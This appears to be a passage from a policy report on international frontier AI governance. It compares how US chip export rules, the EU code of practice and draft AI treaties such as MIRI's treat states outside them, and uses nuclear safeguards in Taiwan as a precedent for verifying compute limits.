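In December 2025, the United States also launched Pax Silica, a political group with a non-binding declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign. Taiwan attended the launch as a guest but did not sign. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026.

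India was not part of the launch but signed on 20 February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi and shortly after reaching a trade deal with Washington that lowered American tariffs. India brought a large market, engineers and a wish to depend less on China. It did not have to open a data centre to inspectors, limit its AI companies or show that its chips stay where they should, whereas the nuclear exemption had at least brought more Indian reactors under inspection.

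Signing does not guarantee chips either. Singapore was a founding signatory, and eleven months later BIS put it on the list of countries at risk of diversion. Israel had also signed, but Holland & Knight points out that under the November rule Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for "authorized" status, which would exempt their manufacturers from a licence requirement. Designers in Taiwan can qualify, so in this one respect Taiwan's position in the industry mattered more than its lack of membership, much as the size of its fishing fleet did in the tuna commissions.

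### Companies outside the European code

In the European Union, the outsiders are companies rather than states. The EU's AI Act requires every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the Union to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to meet these duties. A company that signs the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that does not sign must show this by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses.

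Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed in full, and no major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta kept its right to sell its models in Europe, but the Commission warned that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information, since it would know less about how they were complying.

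The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* reports that the fines are a percentage of global turnover, and that the Union's AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts to help evaluate risks. It also mentions a code of practice with more than 180 signatories, but that is a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. It is too early to know whether officials will accept a good alternative way to prove compliance from a company they find difficult. The design is still fair to outsiders, because the duties are the same for everyone and signing changes only how a company proves that it meets them.

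### Conduct, alignment and who accepts the result

A treaty cannot copy the European code directly, because the AI Act binds Meta whether or not it signs the code, while a state outside a treaty has no such duty. The useful part of the code is that it separates meeting the standard from signing. None of the arrangements between governments separates the two as clearly. The Friends Group and Pax Silica reward a declaration of support, and the Council of Europe's convention so far gives credit for a signature. Chip licensing considers conduct, but also military partnership, investment and a company's nationality.

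Washington can reasonably defend that mixture. Licensing officials have to judge what a buyer will do with a chip for years, and an ally that shares intelligence may be a safer choice than an unfamiliar country with good paperwork. The United States also has no treaty duty to sell chips to anyone. Because the system is a national security policy, it needs much less approval from other countries than an international institution would.

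If other states are meant to see the American chip controls as the start of common rules, the weakness is that the United States writes the conditions, decides who meets them, supplies the goods and imposes the penalties, as it did with China's missile exports. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rule, but China was its target, so their opposition is weak evidence about whether the rule is fair. Brazil and Malaysia are better tests because they are not under an American arms embargo. They could fairly ask why the scheme that let a data centre qualify by its own security no longer exists.

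Chip access of this kind also leaves a later treaty with less to offer. The UAE government already has access to the chips without any limit on the AI it develops, which in the payoff model raises f, the value of staying outside with no deal. Several draft treaties would make access to the same chips depend on limits and inspection, so by joining, the UAE would accept conditions on chips it now gets without them. The nuclear suppliers lost leverage over India in the same way. Washington could avoid this with G42 and Core42, whose approval lapses in April 2027, but the UAE government's own access has no expiry date.

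## How draft treaties on frontier AI treat non-parties

Researchers have drafted several treaties that would limit frontier AI development, though no government has adopted one. Most depend on controlling advanced chips, which the United States now licenses for export country by country. The drafts differ on whether a state must join to get chips or can qualify through its conduct.

### The MIRI agreement

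The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American research group, argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades, while leaving existing AI systems in use.

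Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so the draft limits training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). It also limits how many chips anyone may hold outside monitored sites, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit.

| Activity in a member state | Rule | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 |
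| Further training of an older model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance and get written approval | Sixteen H100s reach 10^22 in about a week and 10^24 in about two years |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Small experiments and hobby projects |
| Holding chips equal to more than 16 H100s in one cluster | Only in declared, monitored facilities, within 120 days | About $500,000 worth of chips in 2025 |

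The draft's limits are strict. The American export rule of November 2026 regulates computing power rented to Chinese companies only once it reaches about 750 H100s, nearly fifty times the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by unanimous decision. It would approve short-notice inspections, appoint the head of a technical body and amend the agreement for all members. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. If Brazil joined, a Brazilian university that wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The Council could admit other countries, but MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of these two.

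### What members would withhold

Under Article I, only members would be allowed to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Under Article VI, members would apply a presumption of denial to exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, as members of the Missile Technology Control Regime do for exports of complete rockets.

Article VI also covers ordinary processors. Members could sell outsiders any computer chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology only if the technical body authorised and tracked the sale. Manufacturers have used 28-nanometre technology since about 2011, so the rule covers the main processors of nearly all current phones and laptops. An outsider with no interest in training AI would still depend on the technical body's approval for much of its electronics.

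Other duties cover people and companies abroad. Members must not fund, host, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. All three governments would be responsible for stopping it. In a post on states outside the agreement, MIRI adds that researchers who move to one to continue banned work should know that they risk arrest.

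Outsiders could still rent computing power in member states, where inspectors would monitor its use. Scher and colleagues say members could end this access too if necessary. Renting is the draft's most generous term for outsiders, and it carries little risk, because the chips stay where members can inspect them or switch them off.

Members would also have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop an outsider from developing superintelligence. Except in an emergency, they would begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, Article XII would let a member sabotage the outsider's project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force.

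### The harm outsiders could do

MIRI grants that a single reckless project outside the agreement could undo the restraint of every member. It also lists several lesser harms:

- Members would have to monitor every outsider, and the expense could put small countries off joining early, when few members share it.
- Member states could secretly collaborate with outsiders, for example by moving research to places that nobody monitors.
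- Researchers could move there as well, and even a few would help, because not many people can advance the frontier.
- Outside companies could undercut competitors that pay for safety and monitoring, giving companies in undecided countries a reason to lobby against membership.
- Research on algorithms and chips in outside countries would reduce the amount of hardware a dangerous project needs.
- If members doubted that they could stop an outsider's dash for superintelligence, those with their own chips might leave and race it.

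Nearly all of these harms depend on what the outsider does. If an outsider followed the members' limits and research bans, members would bear only the cost of monitoring it, and inspectors at its data centres would reduce that cost.

MIRI's remedy is to get outsiders to join. Members would have access to shared computing clusters for socially useful work, poorer countries would get technical help, and the founders would do much of the expensive early monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face restrictions on raw materials for chips and import bans on their AI services, though the draft's articles do not require the bans, which members could adopt separately. Members could also make and own chips "without a protective response from other states", which Scher and colleagues count as an incentive. In the payoff model, this incentive works by lowering f, the value of staying outside with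 no deal, because part of the reward is the removal of a threat.

Like the ozone and chemical weapons bans, such measures would probably do little to move a government set on building what the treaty forbids. MIRI relies instead on denying that government chips. Without them it could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and any chips it already had would wear out or become obsolete. MIRI says this would work only if the countries that now hold very large numbers of advanced chips were members.

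MIRI hopes that adherence to the draft treaty will at least match adherence to the NPT. But India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and Scher and colleagues compare one superintelligence built by an outsider to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that comparison holds, matching the NPT's record would not be enough, which explains why the draft goes much further than the NPT in its treatment of outsiders.

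### An outsider that keeps every limit

Suppose a country outside the agreement has a data centre with 5,000 H100s. It uses them only to run existing models, obeys every limit that members obey and invites inspectors. The table compares how the draft treats this country with how it treats a member that behaves the same way.

| | Member | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the data centre | Allowed, with monitoring | Article I reserves such chips for members |
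| Replacing worn-out chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Buying ordinary modern processors | No restriction | Only with the technical body's authorisation |
| Training a model with 10^23 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve | No procedure for getting approval |
| Renting chips in a member state | Allowed, with monitoring | Allowed, with monitoring, unless members end it |
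| Disputing an attack on its facilities | May complain to the Council | No right to complain |

The rule on training is the most dangerous for non-parties. Under Article II, members would assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the Article IV limits was aimed at superintelligence, and Article XII allows force against development with that aim. A non-party could therefore be attacked for a training run that American and Chinese inspectors would approve in a member state, because the draft gives it no way to seek the same approval.

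Inviting inspectors would give a state outside the treaty some protection. Article XII requires credible evidence of dangerous activity, and a clean inspection would make it harder for members to claim they had it. If members had already acted against the state, for example by attacking it, they would have to stop once the coalition certified that the activity had ended, whether or not the state had joined. But under the draft, verified conduct would not entitle a state outside the treaty to buy chips.

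A presumption of denial allows exceptions. The technical body might approve a sale to a non-party that is under inspection, provided that neither the United States nor China vetoed it. But the draft has no criteria for such an approval, so it would be an exception for one named country, like the one India received from the nuclear suppliers, and it would be hard to reconcile with Article I.

Scher and colleagues justify the chip rules by the need for supervision, writing that members accept the risks of chips "only in cases where the chips are subject to monitoring". A non-party that accepted the same monitoring would meet this condition, but it would still fail the test in the articles, which is membership.

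That test is reasonable because membership includes more than inspection. A member also restricts research, controls its exports and accepts strict terms for leaving. It must give 12 months' notice, and in that time hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. An outsider that had only invited inspectors could send them home and keep its chips, so the members could not safely treat it like a member until it accepted similar obligations. But a state can accept such obligations in a separate agreement, as India did for its listed reactors.

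One reason a state willing to do all this might not join is that it might not be able to. None of the draft's fifteen articles sets out how a new state joins, so under the general law of treaties it would need the agreement of the states that negotiated the text. If those were the United States and China, either could keep a willing country out and then deny it chips for not being a member. Scher and colleagues want as many members as possible, so they would presumably want a final text to prevent this.

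Taiwan's position is harder to resolve. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware, and China would sit on the Council. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the agreement without signing it, as it does with the NPT. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open its facilities to inspection, perhaps through a formal arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants.

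This is behaviour-based engagement, but it appears only in the notes to the draft. Read literally, the articles would stop Taiwan from owning AI chips and require members to refuse by default to sell it the machines that make them. The agreement could hardly work without Taiwan's factories, so members would have to make an exception. A smaller territory with the same legal problem would have no such leverage if members needed nothing from it.

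### Drafts that would certify or cap

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, 2023) proposes treating jurisdictions according to their conduct. An International AI Organization would judge whether each jurisdiction's oversight of AI met international standards, and certify those that passed. Participating states would ban imports of goods from uncertified jurisdictions if AI was used in the supply chain. They could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips and other inputs. To be certified, a jurisdiction might have to apply both restrictions itself, much as the ozone treaty requires an exempted non-party to refuse trade with other non-parties.

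The model comes partly from the bodies that set international rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, the money-laundering body, assesses many countries outside its membership and publicly lists those with serious weaknesses. A similar AI organisation could certify a state that had not joined the organisation or any treaty, provided the organisation agreed to examine non-members. It could also certify Taiwan, because it would certify "jurisdictions", a term that does not imply statehood.

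Certification has two weaknesses. It covers civilian AI, so a state might pass while its armed forces trained models of any size. It also assesses a system of regulation, and China's missile export law was good but achieved little when officials chose not to use it. The import ban would be hard to enforce, because customs officers can find a CFC in a refrigerator but cannot tell whether an engineer used an AI model to design the refrigerator. The ozone treaty's members considered a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and never adopted one.

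Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement (2025) has a simpler penalty. States could not import advanced chips unless an International AI Agency had certified their national rules on frontier AI. On its face, the condition is the quality of a state's regulation, so a well-regulated state outside the agreement could qualify unless the agency certified only its own members. Belfield compares the agreement to the NPT and models the agency on the IAEA, which has members outside the NPT, such as India.

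Belfield also imagines the United States and its allies training frontier models in a joint project. A certified state outside that alliance could buy chips but would have no share in the most capable models. India objected to a similar division of states into two classes in the NPT.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would require audits of any model trained above a compute threshold, and of its developer's security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. A developer in a non-member state could volunteer for the same audits, but the institutes could not make it pause unless its government agreed. The treaty's central provisions concern oversight rather than trade, so a state would lose little by staying out unless members added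 penalties. China does not belong to the existing network of institutes, which would make it awkward for the network to judge Chinese companies.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty centers on a global cap on the compute used to develop any AI system. It leaves members to negotiate an enforcement agency later, so it does not settle who would judge compliance. The cap could be global only if every state accepted it, but the cap itself includes no reward for non-parties that stay below it and no penalty for those that exceed it.

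The certification schemes are therefore the ones under which a state could get credit for good conduct without joining. This is because an organisation with published standards would judge that conduct, whereas the MIRI draft leaves the decision to two governments that are also the leading competitors in AI.

### Rule by two powers

The MIRI agreement could look like a cartel to other governments. The United States and China would keep control of the rules, allocate access to the most valuable hardware and prevent anyone else from catching up. They would also receive all the unfiltered information the technical body gathered from declarations and inspections, for use in their own intelligence assessments.

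The charge is only partly fair. The ban on large training runs would burden the United States and China most, because most frontier developers are there. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The two countries would also fund the regular budget, so small members would not be paying for an institution they did not control.

Scher and colleagues answer that the Council reflects where power over AI lies, and that a small body can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. They leave the rest of the Council's membership to negotiation and let the Council invite selected treaty members to its discussions. The need for speed does not explain why the Council should be able to rewrite the whole agreement without a vote by the other members. It is a good reason to let a few officials lower a compute threshold quickly, but the draft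 already lets the head of the technical body do that for thirty days. Scher and colleagues also liken the Council to the board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board is larger, with 35 member countries.

Buchanan and Keohane's condition of ongoing consent by democratic states is especially hard to meet here. A democracy that joined and later disliked an amendment could only recommend a change or withdraw, and if it withdrew it would lose its large chip clusters. Some governments might accept every technical limit and still refuse to join on these terms. In the payoff model, their s, the political cost of joining, would be high for reasons unrelated to AI. The Council's design could therefore keep cooperative states outside the treaty, and the articles have no category for them.

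MIRI's proposed path to the agreement is more open to other countries than the agreement itself. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and secure channels between officials, and other countries could then voluntarily disclose their data centres and large models. The two governments' new channel for AI incidents resembles one of these early steps, but neither has committed to the rest.

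### A rival supply of chips

Denying outsiders chips gives them a reason to make their own. But MIRI considers it virtually impossible for an outsider to produce the most advanced hardware if China, the United States and their close allies are all in the agreement. American companies design most AI chips, TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three South Korean and American companies dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need. China has been trying to reproduce each stage, but MIRI describes its progress as slow.

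This answer is convincing for countries such as Brazil or Iran, but it does not apply to the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan or Taiwan, whose companies provide essential parts of the supply chain. If one of these stayed outside, the members would need its products as much as it needed theirs. The threat of exclusion is therefore weakest against the places the coalition most needs, and members would have to offer them another incentive to join.

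Better algorithms could also reduce an outsider's need for chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a developer could match today's 10^24 FLOP model using about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could then train it in nine days, rather than the roughly two years they need now. Progress would probably be slower if members stopped their own research and kept their researchers from helping outsiders, and MIRI expects that a country with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. Even so, chip denial would give less protection the longer an outsider's research continued.

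Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a treaty, and that a few states with less but still significant ability to develop frontier AI have not. According to Finke, if one of these states gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members, a member might argue that circumstances had changed fundamentally, which is, under narrow conditions, a lawful ground for leaving a treaty.

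In Finke's main example, an outsider that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest large data centre so far took around four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which would let members leave in time to stay ahead. The MIRI draft would instead make a departing member wait a year and give up its chips. A member that feared an outsider therefore could not leave in order to race, and would have to rely on the coalition to stop the outsider.

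Both approaches depend on knowing what outsiders are building. Finke's four months are based on the assumption that members cannot reliably predict or prevent growth in an outsider's computing capacity. If an outsider admitted inspectors, members would get earlier warning and have less reason to leave the treaty over a false alarm. If members refused to deal with the outsider, they would have to rely on satellites, informants and intelligence services.

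### Force without consent

Two governments cannot cancel a third government's right not to be attacked through an agreement it has not consented to. Article XII therefore relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and claims that the speed of the threat may justify acting first. Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers accept action against an imminent attack, but enforcing a ban on precursors to superintelligence would mean acting much earlier than that.

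Scher and colleagues reply that states will act against grave threats regardless of a treaty's terms. They argue that explicitly mentioning the possibility of force, which most agreements don't do, deters violators more effectively and allows the treaty to set limits. Under Article XII, force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Members may not use it to seize territory or change a regime, and they must explain publicly what they are attacking and what would make them stop.

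These limits are better than none, but the procedure for enforcing them is weak. The Executive Council reviews each action and decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. The attacked state could not bring a complaint, because only members may use the dispute process. Members would also have promised not to retaliate against an action that met the rules, so an outsider's allies might already have agreed not to retaliate on its behalf.

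Scher and colleagues' examples do little to settle whether force would work. They cite the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, but Iran was a member of the NPT, so these were not attacks on a state for refusing to join. North Korea, which had left the treaty, kept its weapons despite severe sanctions, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties were not enough.

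The threat could also make outsiders more secretive. A government that expected an attack on any large cluster would have a reason to hide its chips or place them under a mountain, and not to tell inspectors where they were. Under the present text, an outsider that accepted inspection would take a greater risk than one that refused it, because declaring a data centre would tell members its location without giving the outsider any right to keep the data centre.

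A Security Council decision would be easier to defend than action by one member, and Article XII lists an appeal to the Council among the steps to try first. The United States and China could propose a resolution on AI chips modelled on Resolution 1540, but Russia, France and Britain could each veto it, which would give them a say in rules that the MIRI draft leaves to two governments.

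## Checking the conduct of a state outside an AI treaty

Members can give an outsider credit for keeping to the treaty's limits only if they can find out whether it does. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow an AI agreement without signing it, as it does with the NPT. IAEA inspectors have worked in Taiwan for more than fifty years, although Taiwan can join neither the agency nor the treaty. For the first part of that time, Taiwan was also trying to acquire the means to build a nuclear bomb.

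### Inspectors in a territory that cannot join

The United States at first inspected Taiwan's nuclear plants under a 1955 nuclear cooperation agreement, according to the Taiwanese Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA*. In 1964 the two governments transferred the inspections to the IAEA. Taiwan signed the NPT in 1968, but on 25 October 1971 the United Nations gave China's seat to the government in Beijing, and Taiwan also lost its place in the IAEA that year. On 6 December, the IAEA, Taiwan and the United States signed a three-way agreement that still governs the inspections.

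Under the agreement known as INFCIRC/158 (IAEA, *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement*, 1972), the IAEA keeps an inventory of the nuclear equipment and material that Taiwan gets from the United States, including any plutonium made with them. Taiwan promises not to use anything in the inventory for a military purpose. Plutonium counts as part of the inventory from the moment a reactor produces it, so Taiwan cannot keep it out by failing to report it. Taiwan may move material in the inventory to a new facility only after the IAEA has accepted that facility for inspection.

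The United States kept its own right to inspect in Taiwan, but suspended it for items on the IAEA's list. If the IAEA can no longer check an item, the item comes off the list and the American right to inspect it applies again. Inspection could therefore continue even if the arrangement between Taiwan and the IAEA broke down.

The safeguards agreement INFCIRC/158 deals with American supplies to Taiwan. A separate agreement (IAEA, *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement*, 1969) covered the research reactor that Taiwan bought from Canada. In 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan put all its present and future nuclear facilities under the safeguards in their cooperation agreement. In 1978 the United States began negotiating a confidential assurance that Taiwan considered itself bound by the NPT. In 1998 Taiwan exchanged letters with the IAEA to accept the measures of the Model Additional Protocol,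 which help inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work.

None of these steps required anyone to call Taiwan a state. An August 2025 IAEA report refers to it in a footnote as "Taiwan, China". *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan*, published by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, lists 40 person-days of safeguards work in the second half of 2024 and 68 in the first half of 2025. About half of the work in late 2024 was at a new dry store for spent fuel.

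### How Taiwan's weapons work ended

Taiwan's government began working towards a bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964. By 1972 American intelligence thought the Canadian reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. Taiwan also needed a reprocessing plant to extract that plutonium from spent fuel. The table draws mainly on the declassified American documents published in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007).

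| Year | How the work came to light | What Washington obtained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Intelligence on talks with Belgian and French companies | An assurance that Taiwan had dropped its plan for a reprocessing plant | New talks with suppliers by 1976 |
| 1976 | Embassy reports, and discoveries by the IAEA's head of safeguards | A promise to stop all reprocessing work | Contact with a Dutch firm within months |
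| 1977 | Visits by American experts and an IAEA inspector | A temporary reactor shutdown and the closure of a laboratory | Suspicions of secret uranium enrichment in 1978 |
| 1978 | A visit by American experts to a military research institute | A written pledge never to develop nuclear weapons | A secret separation plant in the 1980s |
| 1988 | A CIA informant | The end of the plant and the reactor | Fuller inspection, and no known revival |

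Inspectors contributed most in the 1970s. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) calls the IAEA's role in discovering the secret work vital. Taiwan volunteered little about its plutonium facilities, so the agency set out to inspect every nuclear site, added cameras at the research reactor and examined the reactor's spent fuel. In 1977 an inspector found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. Someone could have removed fuel through it, but inspectors found no sign that anyone had.

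In the 1980s the decisive evidence about Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme came from an informant, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi. Chang, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, became a CIA informant in 1984 and left for the United States in January 1988. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* quotes the nuclear analyst David Albright as saying that Chang gave Washington evidence "that Taiwan couldn't deny". American officials then visited the institute and found a shielded facility for handling radioactive material, where Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Defense One (2020) puts Taiwan at one to two years from a weapon when the programme ended.

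Chang's career also suggests that inspectors can miss weapons research done on computers. After he returned from American training in 1977, he led the development of computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions. American experts visited the same institute in May 1979, found its staff "highly cooperative" and apparently saw no suspect research. They were concerned with fuel, reactors and laboratories, and simulations produce no plutonium for inspectors to find.

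American pressure ended each episode because Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence and for nuclear supplies. Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Even so, the pressure produced only promises until inspectors and an informant gave Washington evidence that was hard to dispute. Burr observes that the United States had no such power over India or Pakistan. Many states outside an AI treaty would also be harder to compel than Taiwan was.

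Taiwan would matter more to an AI treaty than it did to the NPT, because its factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Inspectors there could record new chips before they left the factory, rather than having to find them after traders had dispersed them. IAEA inspections in Taiwan continued after China joined the agency in 1984, so a similar arrangement for chips may be possible without settling Taiwan's status. However, chip inspectors would see the trade secrets of Taiwan's most valuable industry, so Taiwan would have more to lose from a leak than it does with nuclear inspections.

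### Methods that need no consent

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI report, surveys ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a mid-2025 brief by independent scientists, discusses similar methods. Both concentrate on computing power, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and few companies make them. The table groups the main methods by whether the state being checked must agree to them.

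| Method | What it can establish | Readiness in 2026 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without consent** | | | |
| Supply-chain records | How many chips a country bought, and from whom | Exporters already keep them for licensing | Smuggled or resold chips, and what any chip is doing |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are, and roughly how big | Usable for large sites | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing |
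| Intelligence | Plans, purchases and secret sites | Long established, but uneven | Whatever sources do not know; it can also be wrong |
| **With consent** | | | |
| Declarations | What the state admits to having | Could begin at once | Anything the state leaves out |
| Site visits | How many chips are at a site, and whether they stay there | Could begin at once | Undeclared sites, and activity between visits |
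| Chip-use monitoring | Whether a large training run took place | Simple methods are possible, but nobody has proved tamper-resistant ones against a hostile state | Chips outside the system, and most of what a model can do |
| Interviews | The purpose of a project, and work nobody declared | Could begin at once | Whatever staff do not know or are afraid to say |

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for hidden data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites, so a search for one huge building could miss the run. Chip sales records give treaty members a first estimate of an outsider's computing power. The estimate becomes less reliable if chips change hands or the outsider rents computing power abroad.

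Satellite images and power data can reveal only large AI sites. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with the rest of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, which requires a substation and a large cooling plant, but a site with 1,000 needs about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Even at a large site, an observer cannot tell from a photograph whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

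Intelligence can reveal the purpose of a state's activities, as it did in Taiwan, but other members may have to trust one government's account, as they did with American findings on China's missile exports.

### What consent adds

Inspectors who can enter a data centre can count the chips and install cameras to show whether any are removed. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that governments could start such visits immediately, because the visits need little new technology. Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the response time shows roughly how far each chip is from a server. This method would spare a state the visits, but the chips would need better protection against tampering.

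Knowing how chips are used is harder. In one approach, similar to a financial audit, the operator keeps a register of what each chip did, and inspectors check it by rerunning some of the recorded jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The aim is to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run. At the rate used in the next part of this section, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, while 1,000 H100s provide 8.76 million chip-hours in a year. The operator would have to account for about 92 percent of those hours to rule out a run. With 100,000 chips, the share rises to 99.9 percent, which leaves almost no room for lost records.

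Limits on the connections between chips would avoid much of this accounting. For example, inspectors could let groups of 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside link would be fast enough to send text to customers but too slow to coordinate a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the operator's code.

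A more ambitious method would attach a secure processor to each chip to record or restrict its work. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Among the experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted about such hardware, optimists expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, and pessimists considered it impossible. Even the optimistic estimate, counted from mid-2025, puts large-scale production in 2027, so a treaty negotiated in 2026 could not depend on such processors.

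All these methods measure computing power better than they measure danger. According to the Board, researchers cannot yet examine a model's inner workings reliably enough to verify them for another party. Inspectors could test a model's abilities in a protected computing environment that hides the model's code from the testers and the test questions from the developer. Recent chips can provide such an environment, but probably not one secure enough to stop a determined government, and the tests themselves are at an early stage.

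Interviews can reveal activity that the equipment does not record, including research into algorithms that would let a developer use fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for verifying a wide range of claims. But a state's employees may not feel free to talk, even if the state consents to interviews. Taiwan's arrest warrant for Chang stayed in force until 2000, and he has never returned. An engineer with something to report would want to know what protection the inspectors could offer.

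Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. An outside state's consent to such access therefore matters more in 2026 than it would once members had devices that could report reliably from a distance.

### How often to check

The time between checks should depend on how quickly the outsider could do something banned. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, which is around 40 percent of its maximum. The MIRI draft's estimate that sixteen chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP assumes they run at full speed. The time a run takes is

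time in seconds = total operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 × number of chips).

The table applies this to the MIRI draft's thresholds for approval (10^22 FLOP) and for an outright ban (10^24).

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | About 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 5,000 | 83 minutes | 6 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

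A yearly review suits a fishing fleet, because a commission that discovers overfishing can cut the next year's quota. It is also enough for a cluster of 16 chips, which after a year would still be far from the higher limit. But it is too infrequent for a data centre with 100,000 chips, which could complete more than 1,200 banned runs in that time.

Fixed visits also let an operator who knows the dates start a banned run just after one visit and finish before the next. Random visits prevent such planning but must be frequent. Suppose inspectors can recognise a banned run only while it is under way. If the run takes 29 days on 1,000 chips, twelve random visits a year have a 63 percent chance of catching it, and 36 visits have a 95 percent chance. On 100,000 chips, the same run takes seven hours, and even 365 random visits a year would catch it only about a quarter of the time.

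Reliable records improve those odds, since an inspector who arrives in December can still find a training run from March. But by then the developer has had the model for nine months and may have copied it. Members that want to stop a run at a large data centre therefore need continuous monitoring or a physical limit on what the chips can do. India's safeguards agreement similarly allows inspectors in at all times once a reactor's capacity passes a threshold.

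Limits on connections do not remove the need for visits either. At the rate in the table, a group of 128 H100s working alone would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 226 days. Smaller groups would take longer, but the largest existing models would also be harder to run on them.

The country's total number of chips may matter more than the number at each site. If an outsider can link 100 data centres of 1,000 chips each, a schedule that allows a month for each site is far too slow. Better algorithms would also shorten the intervals. At the pace of improvement Scher and colleagues cite, the time 1,000 chips need to produce an equally able model could fall from 29 days to under ten after one year.

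### Whether engagement tells members more

Treaty members can get inspectors into an outside state's facilities only by dealing with that state, so engagement should improve what members know about it. The nuclear record mostly supports this, although it also shows that members learn little about facilities the inspectors do not enter.

North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009. Foreign governments have since relied on satellite images, signs of nuclear tests and other intelligence, with which they can detect an explosion but cannot reliably count warheads. Inspectors have broad access in Taiwan, and Defense One reported in 2020 that the IAEA had reached its "broader conclusion" about Taiwan every year since 2006. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* explains that this conclusion covers all nuclear material in a state, including material the state might not have declared.

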